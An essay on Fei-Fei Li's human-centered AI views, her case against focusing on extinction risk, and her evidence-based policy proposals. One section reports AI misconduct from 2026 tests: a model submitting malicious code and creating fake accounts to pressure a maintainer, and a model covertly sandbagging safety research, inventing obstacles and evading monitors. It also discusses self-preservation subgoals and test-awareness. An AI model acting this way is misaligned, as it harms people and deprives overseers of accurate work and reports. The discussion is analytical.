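# Fei-Fei Li's views on AI risk and human-centered AI

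## Who Fei-Fei Li is and what she means by human-centered AI

Fei-Fei Li (born 1976) is a Chinese-born American computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with images. Journalists often call her the "godmother of AI". She led the ImageNet project, whose labeled photographs helped start the current era of AI, and co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). Since 2023 she has sat on the scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General, and in November 2026 she became chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD.

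Li holds that AI is a tool and that its dangers come from the people who build and use it. She regards talk of human extinction as a distraction from more immediate harms, wants policy to be based on evidence, and asks governments to pay for computing power that universities cannot afford. She calls this outlook human-centered AI. By this she means AI that draws on the study of human intelligence, that augments people instead of replacing them, and whose developers pay attention to its effects on society.

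### Career

Li studied physics at Princeton and then took a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology that combined AI with computational neuroscience. She made her name with an idea about data, which she explained to Dawn Nakagawa, host of the Berggruen Institute's *Futurology* podcast, in a conversation that a Chinese news site later published in translation as 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026). In the mid-2000s, researchers were trying many kinds of learning algorithms. A program that learns about cats has to generalize, which means recognizing cats it has never seen, as a child does after seeing a few pictures. Li and her students concluded that no algorithm would do this well without far more data than anyone was then using.

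Li and her colleagues assembled ImageNet, a collection of 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and offered it both as training material and as a test. The categories came from WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller had created to organize the concepts of English. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin. In Li's account, this moment brought together ImageNet's data, neural network algorithms, and the computing power of Nvidia's graphics chips. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has dominated AI ever since.

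Li was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud from 2017 to 2018. In 2019 she founded Stanford HAI with John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost, and the computer scientists Chris Manning and James Landay. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, which builds world models, AI models that represent, generate or predict three-dimensional environments. AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in stock and announced on 16 November that the deal had closed. According to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), Li is executive vice president and chief scientist at AMD and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su.

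Li has kept several posts at Stanford but no longer helps run the institute. In May 2026 the university merged Stanford HAI with its data science program under Landay (Stanford University, *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, 2026). Li became co-chair of the advisory council and special advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin. On 26 November, ten days after the AMD deal closed, Stanford HAI's *About* page still listed her in both roles, and as founding director, senior fellow and Sequoia Professor of Computer Science.

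### The three parts of human-centered AI

Li explained human-centered AI to general readers in a New York Times essay on 7 March 2018, while she was still at Google. She gave it three goals. AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, it should enhance people rather than replace them, and concern for its effect on humans should guide each step of its development. *Fei-Fei Li* (Tony, 2018), a post on a university blog, reprinted the essay the same day.

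When Stanford HAI opened a year later, Li made these its founding principles. She explained them to Anne-Marie Slaughter in New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, where she put the effect on society first. Stanford HAI now uses its initials to stand for the same principles, with H for human impact, A for augmenting people, and I for inspiration from human intelligence.

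The case for greater depth began with an error by an image-captioning program in Li's own laboratory. The program described a photograph as a man riding a horse but missed that both were made of bronze. Li asked how machines that missed so much could anticipate what people need, and looked to psychology, cognitive science and sociology. Current models can tell a statue from a rider, but her conversation with Slaughter included a harder example. A rescue robot would need to understand where an injured person feels pain, what emotional state they are in and how they can move. Li did not think this required imitating the human mind. Machines have better memories than people and can combine more data, and she wanted them to use those strengths while understanding people well enough to work alongside them.

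World Labs continues this line of research. Li told Nakagawa that she would consider the main part of spatial intelligence solved once a machine could take any single photograph and work out the whole three-dimensional scene, as a person does when walking into a room.

Augmentation is the part of human-centered AI that Li has worked on longest, mostly in hospitals. In *It's On Us*, a Caltech interview for alumni, she said that an intensive care nurse performs more than 100 different tasks, many of which involve typing into a computer and keep the nurse away from the patient. She also cited infections that patients catch in hospital, which by her figure kill more than 90,000 people a year in the United States. Her team therefore studied how AI could monitor wards and homes for the elderly, including whether staff clean their hands. Later she described two systems that likewise leave people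 to act on what the AI detects: a camera system that alerts someone when a patient falls, and software that tracks changes in laboratory results.

Hospitals have begun to buy such systems. Emory, a hospital group in Georgia, extended AI fall alerts to five hospitals after falls reportedly declined in a pilot, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). One pilot is weak evidence that the alerts reduce falls. Li had no part in the project, but it is very close to the use she had proposed.

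A sensor can catch a fall only if it observes the patient almost constantly, and a sensor that checks hand-washing also observes the staff. In the High Signal podcast episode *How Human-Centered AI Actually Gets Built* (2025), Li acknowledged that, even with the best intentions, sensors for elderly and chronically ill people can intrude on privacy or take away a person's control over their own life. Her remedy was to keep the dignity of the individual at the core of the design. That is a sound starting point, but two people who both care about dignity could still disagree about how long a hospital should keep the recordings, or whether a manager may use them to discipline a nurse.

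Nurses' accounts suggest that AI tools can also add to their work. Wells and Park (2026) open *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, with a fictional nurse whose night shift they assembled from the accounts of real nurses. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her with an alert and sends her to a patient at risk of falling. She spends much of the night correcting AI-written summaries, and she is working that shift only because she could not find anyone with the power to override the scheduling software. Li presents fall alerts as a relief for nurses, but for this nurse the alert is another order to follow. A composite character cannot show how common this is, but her story suggests that whether a tool augments a worker depends heavily on who controls it, which the designer of a sensor does not decide.

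Li's remaining goal, concern for AI's effects on people, includes these questions of power. In 2018 she conceded that no amount of ingenuity would fully remove the threat to jobs, and she also named bias, privacy and international rivalry as dangers. She wrote that universities, governments and companies would all have to respond, and that computer scientists would have to work with people from the social sciences and humanities. One example is the Ethics and Society Review, which Stanford HAI piloted in 2021 for its research grants. It raises a project's social effects while the institute is awarding funding, when researchers can still change their plans.

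### A tool without values of its own

All three goals rest on Li's claim that AI is a tool. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a spring 2024 interview with the journal Issues in Science and Technology, she said that developing AI in a human-centered way means recognizing that "tools don't have independent values—their values are human values." She had earlier credited the thought to Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology. Li concludes that people are responsible for what AI does, and she pictures their responsibility as a set of rings. The innermost is the individual, whose dignity, job and creative work AI can support or damage. The next is the community, where AI can worsen bias between groups. Then comes society, which may gain new medicines but also suffer disinformation and painful changes in the labor market. She added that higher productivity does not automatically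 lead to shared prosperity.

She applies the same reasoning to new technology. In an October 2026 interview for the Hoover Institution, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), Li pointed out that the generative methods used to simulate environments for robots and medicine can also produce deepfakes. She wanted lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and engineers to build the defenses together.

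"Machine values are human values" can be read in two ways, though. It can mean that some person or institution has to answer for whatever a machine does, or that what a machine does reflects what its makers wanted. Bias in AI systems supports the first reading much better than the second. In PBS's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), the interviewer Margaret Hoover raised an incident from Li's memoir in which software had labeled Black people as gorillas. Li replied that people take part in every step, from choosing and labeling the data to designing the algorithm, so a wider range of people should be involved. She co-founded AI4ALL, a nonprofit that grew out of a 2015 summer camp for high-school girls, for the same reason. Her reply is a good one, but nobody had set out to produce that label. It came from what the makers had overlooked, so a system can evidently behave in ways that none of them intended.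 Much of the disagreement between Li and those who fear for human survival is about how far such behavior could go.

Li's insistence on augmentation has become partly an argument about vocabulary. She told Nakagawa that she is uncomfortable when people attach the word "replace" to AI, and that the public should speak of enhancing people. On the Huberman Lab podcast in August 2026, she asked how AI could replace people at all, as 文婷 (2026) reported in *李飞飞最新访谈*.

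Li's readers immediately raised the obvious economic objection. Tony, in the post that reprinted her 2018 essay, quoted Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, as saying, "If technology can replace human beings on the job, it will." Aoun argued that stopping employers from adopting labor-saving machines would require changing the basic incentives of a market economy. Saying "augment" instead of "replace" does not change those incentives. But Li told Nakagawa only that she hopes AI will augment people, a more modest claim than the slogan suggests. She added that AI is a means, and that the end is a good society in which everyone can flourish. Read that way, her objection to "replace" describes what designers and governments should aim for rather than forecasting what will happen to jobs.

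### The memoir

Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, appeared in November 2023. She told High Signal that its central theme is the "north star", a question or conviction that guides a life's work. Hers was at first pure curiosity about intelligence. She entered the field when hardly anyone outside it cared about AI, and it felt private to her.

In *My North Star for the Future of AI*, an essay that the Atlantic published in the same month as the book, Li (2023) recalled seeing AI spread beyond academia, to billboards for start-ups along a California highway and cover stories in her dentist's waiting room. Whatever academics had once thought AI might become, she wrote, it was "no longer ours to control." Around 2018 she came to see that her generation's research, including her own, was deeply affecting people's lives, and she decided to return to Stanford and build an institute to study those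 effects. The sense of responsibility in her public statements is partly that of someone who helped create the technology.

The Atlantic subtitled her essay with the claim that the most powerful companies in the world would "never get it right without the ethos and values of university scientists." In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era* (2026), Li said she values universities for fundamental research, open science and the training of people who will serve the public good. She also argued that open datasets and shared benchmarks had made some of the most important advances possible. ImageNet is an obvious example. Her worry has since shifted towards resources. She told Nuwer (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li*, that computing power, data and talent were all rapidly concentrating in private companies, which is why she campaigns for public computing.

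Li has made the same move herself, first to Google, then to her own company and now to AMD. She does not object to companies in general and takes pride in what American industry has built. But an argument for the independence of universities carries less weight from an executive of a firm that sells the chips they lack, so her job is relevant to her later statements on the subject.

### The test of weapons

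Military uses of AI are harder to reconcile with human-centered AI than hospital uses are. In 2018, many Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company used AI to analyze drone footage. The New York Times obtained internal emails in which Li supported the contract but did not want Google to mention AI when announcing it. In *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, Gioino (2026) quotes her telling colleagues to avoid the subject "at ALL COSTS". Li warned that weaponized AI was probably among the most sensitive topics in the field. She then told the Times that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project that she thought would weaponize AI. Google did not renew the contract, and Li returned to Stanford later that year.

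Her two positions are compatible if analyzing footage does not count as weaponizing AI, and Google had told its staff that the work was for non-offensive purposes. But the distinction is thin, because armies use drone footage to decide where to strike. The lines the press has quoted from the emails are also mostly about how the project would look rather than whether Google should do it.

By 2026 Li's emphasis had changed. The biographer Walter Isaacson asked her on his podcast about drones and autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Iran, and whether the greater danger lay in military use or in technologists who refuse to help with national security. She answered that it is "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that any tool will stay out of military hands. People had fought with stones, fire, gunpowder and airplanes, and she believed they would fight with AI. She said AI would sometimes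 be necessary to defend peace, and people would sometimes have to control it to prevent needless harm. She called the matter very nuanced and declined to take a side. Gioino, who published the remarks on 29 November, described them as a shift. They do not strictly contradict her 2018 statement, which was about what she herself would work on, because most of what she told Isaacson was a prediction about what armies will do. But in 2018 she had answered a similar question about weapons with a principle rather than calling it complicated.

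The three goals of "human-centered" AI exclude little here. For example, a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage augments the analyst who watches the footage. Its makers can draw on the study of human vision to improve it. They can also weigh its effects carefully and conclude that it will shorten a war. Stanford University reported in May 2026 that Landay was still working to define what the term means in practice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had pressed Li on a related point in a public dialogue, part of which appears in the Dukakis Institute's *will ai enhance or hack humanity*. If AI is to enhance people, someone must decide which human qualities are good, and Harari doubted that the wishes of voters or customers could settle this once technology can manipulate them.

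Li's best available answer comes from her 2024 interview with Issues. Asked about the duties of scientists, she said the limits come from personal values, professional norms and the law, and gave the example that she would not use AI to develop an illegal and harmful drug. On this view, human-centered AI mainly assigns responsibility, and the prohibitions come from those other sources. Assigning responsibility is still useful. Li wrote in 2018 that however autonomous technology becomes, its impact "will always be our responsibility". By that standard, no commander or company could excuse a killing by blaming the machine. Her principles also support an argument against weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. Such weapons replace human judgment where a life is at stake, and it is hard to see how they respect the dignity of the people they target.

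Li did not make that argument to Isaacson, although his question covered autonomous weapons. The illegal drug is an easy case, as she half admitted when she added that most people would refuse too. Much military AI is legal, and professional norms about it are divided. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge to avoid weapons, and in spring 2026 a group of its employees urged the chief executive to turn down classified military work. When the law permits the work and the profession disagrees about it, only personal values remain as a guide, and Li gave a firmer answer on those in 2018 than in 2026.

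## Li's case against the focus on extinction, and the reply to it

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Two of the best-known people who warn of it are Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal. Both did foundational work on deep learning, and journalists call them "godfathers of AI". Li respects their concern but thinks existential risk gets far too much attention.

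### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

Li set out her position in interviews about her memoir. In MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, from November 2023, she said she "absolutely" respected Hinton's view and that people should discuss it. But she saw other risks as "more pressing and urgent", naming misinformation, disruption of work, bias and invasions of privacy, and she was willing to call these catastrophic for society too. Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, a notice of another interview, also reported that existential worries were not her priority.

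On 1 December 2023, the radio host Ira Flatow asked Li whether she rejected the idea of an existential threat. She wanted to be "more nuanced", according to the transcript of Science Friday's *An AI Leader's Human-Centered Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She said that her Stanford colleagues studied everything from Roman archaeology to bacteria, and that the future of intelligent machines was also worth studying. But she objected to the imbalance in public discussion and felt responsible for correcting it.

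Her language then became sharper. At Bloomberg's technology summit in 2024, she described talk of existential risk as "blown out of control". That October, *'Godmother of AI' wants everyone to have a place* (Brice, 2024) quoted her calling AI hype in general "so hyperbolic". By June 2026 she was criticizing optimists as well as pessimists. *Fei-fei Li on AI public discourse* (CEOInterviews) quotes her telling a Bloomberg conference that "doomism" and total utopianism were crowding out other views. She said that "real people" lived and looked for answers between those extremes, and that leaving this middle ground empty made them anxious.

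Her strongest criticism came in August 2026, on Bloomberg's interview program *The Circuit*. According to NetEase's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026), she attacked Silicon Valley's stories about human extinction and AI ruling over people, without naming any company or chief executive. She thought these stories were distracting from real policy work. She also said it was dangerous for anyone to believe they knew better than everybody else what was best for humanity.

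Li's position changed less than her tone. From the start she argued mainly about how much attention the risk of extinction deserved, and she did not claim to have shown that extinction was impossible. Her reasons for giving the risk a low priority differ widely in kind, and some are much stronger than others.

### What today's models are

One reason comes from her understanding of the technology. She explained it most fully when Nakagawa asked whether machines might become conscious. Li had encountered the question as a doctoral student, because one of her supervisors, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, was then studying consciousness with Francis Crick. She and Koch expected people to need less attention to notice something simple, such as a red patch, than to recognize a cat with three colors. Their experiments showed that people need very little attention to recognize animals.

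Li regards consciousness as a continuum that runs from awareness to free will and then to agency. In the transcript that 凤凰网 published, she said she had seen no clear evidence that any machine learning model has the awareness people have. She said models learn patterns from examples and use them to make predictions, and she had seen nothing that went beyond this mathematical explanation. She added that awareness has a lot to do with having a body, which an algorithm lacks.

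When the host of the Huberman Lab podcast asked whether AI could develop drives of its own, Li answered that engineers can set objectives that produce something similar, but that this only adjusts mathematical parameters. She said AI has no real fear, love or empathy, and that when it comforts someone it is applying learned language patterns. 文婷 reported that Li thought it important to explain this to the public.

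This is a reasonable case against crediting current AI with feelings. A mathematical explanation could not rule feelings out by itself, since neuroscientists also hope to explain the human brain in physical terms, and none would conclude that people feel nothing. Li makes the more careful claim that awareness isn't needed to explain anything observed so far, but a system may be dangerous without being aware.

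### Goals without feelings

A model can become good at pursuing a goal without feeling anything about it, as Li's own description of training helps to show. To teach a program to recognize cups, she told Science Friday, engineers show it many pictures and give it the objective of telling cups from everything else. Each time it answers wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts its parameters, so the program improves without having to want to find cups. Engineers now also train models to carry out long tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including behavior nobody foresaw.

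Hinton, who had debated Li in Toronto in 2023, built his argument on this kind of competence. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, where Li also spoke, he said that intelligent AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to "stay alive" and to "get more control". A system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and it can usually do the task better with more money, computers or authority. Because these subgoals help with almost any task, nobody would have to program them in. Li may be right that AI does not fear death, but Hinton's argument does not assume that it does.

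Bengio makes the same point in terms of competition. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that machines much smarter than people, with "their own preservation goals", would be like "a competitor to humanity". They could persuade and manipulate people, having learned from human language and behavior. Bengio also cited experiments in which a model had to choose between preserving its given goals and avoiding a person's death, and sometimes let the person die. The models had no third option, so the experiments show that such a choice is possible but not how often it would arise.

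At Ai4, Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Li replied that this was the wrong framing. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Her objection has some force, because people who survive only because a machine is fond of them have already lost control of their future. But she was describing the result she wants, while Hinton was asking how anyone could secure it once machines are smarter than people. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he had said of such machines in his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024.

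### Misconduct that nobody asked for

Two reports from autumn 2026 bear on this disagreement more directly than the staged dilemmas do. In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The report describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It said no harm resulted.

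The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when researchers asked it separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The harm to the maintainer would have been the same whether or not the model had intentions in the human sense.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November, tested GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks after staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. It did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the problem. An earlier model had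 shown essentially no gap.

The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI could not find the exact cause, even though it had built the model and had full access to the mathematics. This weakens Li's argument from mathematics. She is right that a model's behavior has a mathematical explanation in principle, but that is not much reassurance if nobody can use the mathematics to predict what the model will do.

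Neither report shows a model trying to survive, gain power or harm humanity. OpenAI linked the poor work to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases, so the model was largely at fault for concealing what it did. To cause extinction, a system would have to pursue a harmful aim for a long time while people tried to stop it. These results do not show that any current model could or would do this.

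Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute ran the scenario on them, which fits Li's belief that people can correct what they build. But those models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they do not think anyone is checking. The reports are strong evidence against the view that AI does harm only when a person intends it to, but they do little to reduce the uncertainty about the probability of extinction.

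### Which harms are urgent

Li's claim that present harms are more urgent does not depend on what AI is or whether it has goals. A person who has lost a job or believed a deepfake needs help now, whatever may happen in ten years. By 2026 her concerns also included education. 张静 (2026) reported in *李飞飞：对年轻一代而言，AI最大的风险是剥夺自主性* that Li feared AI would take away young people's motivation and their control over their own learning, which she considered a greater danger than cheating.

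She did not want schools to ban AI. As a student she had struggled with organic chemistry because teaching assistants and professors were available only at certain hours, and she thought an AI tutor would have let her ask many more questions. According to 虎嗅网, she said in the Hoover interview that seeing teachers left behind by the technology pained her most.

The main weakness of the argument is that "urgent" can refer either to when a harm will arrive or to when people must start work to prevent it. If it takes ten years to learn how to control very capable systems, a danger ten years away is already urgent. Bengio expected major risks from AI within five to ten years and said people should prepare for them to come sooner. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to develop AI that does not act on goals of its own and could help keep other systems safe. He also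 wanted independent experts to examine AI companies' safety methods.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Bengio went further and argued that some outcomes are so bad that the risk would be unacceptable "even if there was only a 1% chance" of them. This is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but a poor guide to how much attention it should get. Nobody has measured the probability, and people could make the same argument about many other imaginable disasters. Governments cannot put them all first. Li can reasonably ask why extinction deserves more effort than harms people already suffer.

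However, some of Li's own concerns are also forecasts. She warned that badly used AI might leave future generations without fully developed brains. This may turn out to be true, but no one has yet observed it in a generation of adults. If she can take that possibility seriously because of early signs, she cannot dismiss loss of control simply because it has not happened yet. She would have to argue that the early signs of loss of control are weaker, which is harder to do after the reports of October and November than it was in 2023.

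### Whether extinction talk crowds out other harms

Which harm is more urgent matters less if people can attend to both, and Hinton evidently thinks they can. In his Nobel speech he first discussed divisive online content, mass surveillance and phishing, and he asked governments to give the short-term risks urgent attention. He then turned to machines more intelligent than people.

Li believes that in practice one concern displaces the other. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) similarly argued that the threat of an AI apocalypse, which it called the industry's "extinction pitch", serves to misdirect both opposition and regulation. Companies invite that suspicion when they warn of extinction while building ever stronger models. It applies much less to Hinton, who gave up his job to issue his warning, or to Bengio, who works at a university and a nonprofit. A company's motive for making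 a claim also doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Li's claim, although reading a few headlines is different from years of news coverage.

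The experiments also provide little evidence about legislators. A citizen can worry about both extinction and present harms, but a committee that spends a month on extinction cannot spend the same month on deepfakes. Li's complaint about policy work may therefore be right even if her account of public opinion is wrong. To establish it, she would need to identify measures against present harms that failed or stalled because of the attention to extinction. The two agendas also overlap. A test that catches a model creating fake accounts helps against fraud today and would help against a system trying to escape human control.

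Li's explanation for the public's anxiety has a similar gap. Half of Americans feel more worried than excited about AI in daily life, according to a Pew survey cited in PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* (2026). But many American communities are also fighting data centers over their water and energy use, which people can object to without having heard of existential risk. A few days before Li's August interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of public fear, NetEase reported. He said the industry deserved more criticism for failing to deliver the benefits it had promised.

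Li accepted part of the blame as a scientist and educator, saying in the interview that she sometimes thought "we've done a bad job communicating with the public." She also took the public's fears seriously. AI gives people dignity and agency when it helps them do something they could not do before, she said, and they lose both when it threatens to take their work. This explains the anxiety more convincingly than her remarks about doomsayers do, because it starts from what people stand to lose.

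Her standard for good communication is more doubtful. She told Bloomberg that "everybody loses" if the United States does not show a positive attitude to AI, and attributed the greater optimism of many Asian countries to early education about it. At the time she was running a company that had raised $1 billion in February. Well-informed people may still dislike a technology, so public enthusiasm is not a good measure of how well scientists have explained it.

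### Whether people will stay in charge

Li's argument rests on her belief that people decide what AI does. When Flatow suggested in 2023 that the tools might become more intelligent than the toolmakers, she compared AI to fire, electricity and the personal computer, which had all caused anxiety when they were new. Two years later she still considered technology a net benefit to humanity but said that "we can screw this up", according to Lenny Distilled's *The Godmother of AI on jobs* (2025). In December 2025 she told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that "people are at the heart of everything", according to tim.blog's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI* (2025).

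The British incident partly supports her view, since people chose to give the model internet access and to turn off its safeguards. Hinton and Bengio would hardly disagree, since they address their warnings to the people making such choices. They fear that people will at some point build a system they cannot take back control of. Building it would also be a human decision, and a case of people screwing it up. Li's principle makes people responsible for such a disaster, but it gives no reason to think the disaster is unlikely.

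Her comparisons do not supply one either. Fire can spread beyond anyone's control, but it does not open fake accounts or hide how well it is working. History's other tools are a fair guide, and Li's priorities are sensible, if AI systems remain easy to inspect and switch off, but those tools are a poor guide if systems get better at hiding what they do as they become more capable. The evidence of 2026 does not settle which will happen, but it has made the second possibility harder to dismiss as science fiction.

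Li does not address this possibility in her latest remarks. According to Gioino, Li told Isaacson she hoped people would mostly use AI to create a vibrant economy. Like her comments on war in the same interview, this was about how people choose to use a tool.

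## Evidence-based policy: the Paris speech and what followed

Li considers talk of extinction a distraction for governments and wants them to focus on evidence-based policy instead. By this she means rules based on what AI systems can measurably do, where they fail and whom they harm, along with rules that lead companies and governments to collect such evidence. She gave her best-known account of the idea in February 2025, first in an essay for the Financial Times and then in the opening speech of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

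### From the Security Council to Paris

Li had held parts of this view for some time. In Senate testimony in 2023, which PBS later broadcast in part, she said the US government had a responsibility to lead "the ethical procurement and deployment of these systems". On 19 December 2024 she briefed the UN Security Council at the invitation of US Secretary of State Antony Blinken. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, Li (2024) told the Council that scientific possibility and urgent global responsibility had never before met in this way. According to the UN record of the meeting, she asked governments to strengthen public sector leadership, work together across borders and base policy on evidence.

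The Financial Times essay appeared the week before the Paris summit and set out three principles. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on*, a blog's copy of a press report, reproduces its main passages. Li wrote that policy should follow "science, not science fiction", by which she meant that it should deal with AI as it is and set aside grand scenarios, "whether utopia or apocalypse". She thought it critical for policymakers to understand that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness, because this would let them focus on "vital challenges" instead of far-fetched scenarios.

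Her next principle was that policy should be pragmatic instead of ideological, and should "minimise unintended consequences while incentivising innovation". Finally, she said policy should support the whole AI ecosystem, including universities and the open-source developers who publish models for anyone to use and change. She argued that restricting access to models and computing tools would slow everyone down, especially academics, because they have fewer resources than companies.

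Li repeated these points at the Grand Palais on 10 February. She said that sensationalism had led to "misleading policies of AI governance", and she asked for a more scientific way of "assessing and measuring AI's capability and limitations", as quoted in Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers not to let sci-fi sensationalism shape*. She said a pragmatic approach meant that governments should focus on practical applications and prevent harm there, instead of "hindering the upstream exploration of research".

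Her audience was ready for this. Two earlier summits had concentrated on danger, but speakers in Paris consistently ranked AI's opportunities far above its threats, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) reported that Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, said at the opening ceremony that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world". The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

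Li did not share Vance's position, because she wanted guardrails as well as innovation. But a slogan against science fiction appeals both to people who want better evidence and to people who want no rules, and it gives a government no basis for choosing between those positions.

### Regulating uses and leaving research free

Pragmatism alone does not settle much either. Most legislators consider their own proposals practical, and anyone who weighs innovation against unintended consequences has to decide how much harm to accept. Li makes the principle more specific by saying where rules should apply. She told PBS in May 2025 that she would like governments to encourage "upstream scientific discovery" and to add guardrails as the technology gets closer to consumers, other users and small businesses.

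Suppose a company trains a large general-purpose model, and a medical supplier adapts it to find strokes in brain scans. An upstream rule would apply to the company while it develops the model. The company might have to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, report the results to a government and protect the model from theft, even if no hospital ever used it.

An application rule would bind the supplier, and only when it offered the program for diagnosis. The supplier would have to show a regulator how often the program misses strokes, and in which patients. It might catch 95 of every 100 strokes in the teaching hospital where the supplier tested it, but only 80 in a rural hospital with older scanners. The regulator could then keep it out of rural hospitals, require a radiologist to read every scan, or refuse approval.

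For the stroke patient, the application rule is clearly better, because a test for weapons knowledge would not have revealed any missed strokes. The rule also doesn't restrict a university group that studies brain scans, as long as nobody uses its results to treat patients. The strength of Li's approach is that harm from AI often depends on the setting, and a regulator who knows hospitals can measure it there.

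But the supplier may not know what data the company used to train the model, so it may be unable to explain or correct the missed strokes. If twenty suppliers build on the same model, each has to discover the model's flaws separately. And a regulator of medical devices has no reason to ask about weapons. An upstream rule could deal with these problems once, although it would also burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

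Li's own comparisons support her view that regulation need not stop a technology, but they give little support to a rule that governments should act only on applications. She told PBS that Americans had responded to fatal car accidents with seat belts and speed limits, and had not shut down Ford or General Motors. A speed limit governs how people use a car, but a seat belt rule binds the manufacturer, regardless of where the buyer intends to drive. Her other model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which she wanted to see updated for AI. The FDA also restricts research, since a company needs its permission before testing a new drug on people.

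"Upstream" research also includes both a doctoral student trying out a new training method and a company building a model for hundreds of millions of people. Li's reasons for leaving research free, such as curiosity and the education of scientists, apply mostly to the student. A government could place duties on the largest developers and exempt universities.

### Making developers and governments produce evidence

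The regulator in the stroke example can act because somebody measured the program in two hospitals. For general-purpose models, much of the comparable information stays inside the companies. In a July 2025 article in Science on evidence-based AI policy, Li and 19 other researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, proposed ways to make that information available outside the companies.

Li and her co-authors began by asking what counts as evidence. Health officials generally rely on randomized trials and observational data, while economic officials also accept forecasts based on theory. Li and her co-authors did not choose one standard for AI, but they recommended focusing on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, its marginal risk is small, even if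 the instructions are alarming.

Li and her co-authors' most important proposals concern the companies that develop models. They wanted governments to give these companies incentives to test models for risks before release and to work with trusted outside testers. They said the companies and testers should state publicly who paid for the tests, how much time and access the testers had, and whether the testers were free to publish bad results. On disclosure they went further, asking governments to require major companies to reveal their safety practices to the public as well as to officials. They cited a 2024 index of 14 large AI companies, most of which scored poorly on what they revealed about reducing risk. They also proposed lighter duties for smaller developers and said governments should not rely entirely on computing power or cost to decide which developers the rules cover.

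Other proposals would produce evidence after a model's release. Companies would report harmful incidents, much as operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks under a 2022 US law, although nobody has settled which AI incidents count or who must report them. Governments would also create a legal safe harbor for independent researchers who follow set rules and report their findings responsibly. Researchers who test how easily a model can be misused often have to bypass its safeguards, which breaks most companies' terms of service, so they may lose access or be sued. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates backed a safe harbor in an open letter.

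The article also urged the Trump administration to use the Evidence Act, which the president signed in 2019. The act requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence, share non-sensitive data and appoint an evaluation official. Li and her co-authors also wanted governments to help scientists reach consensus, and they mentioned a UN proposal for an international panel. The UN convened such a panel of 40 experts in March 2026. The Manila Times' *The need for AI governance more urgent than ever* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres asking the panel for a shared understanding of AI "grounded not in ideology, but in science", which is very close to Li's wording in Paris.

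The article went beyond the Paris speech by supporting duties to test a model and disclose the results. These duties fall on the developer regardless of how the model is later used, but they are light and do not restrict what researchers may study. Li had moved in a similar direction in California, where she opposed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and then co-led a state expert report that favored transparency.

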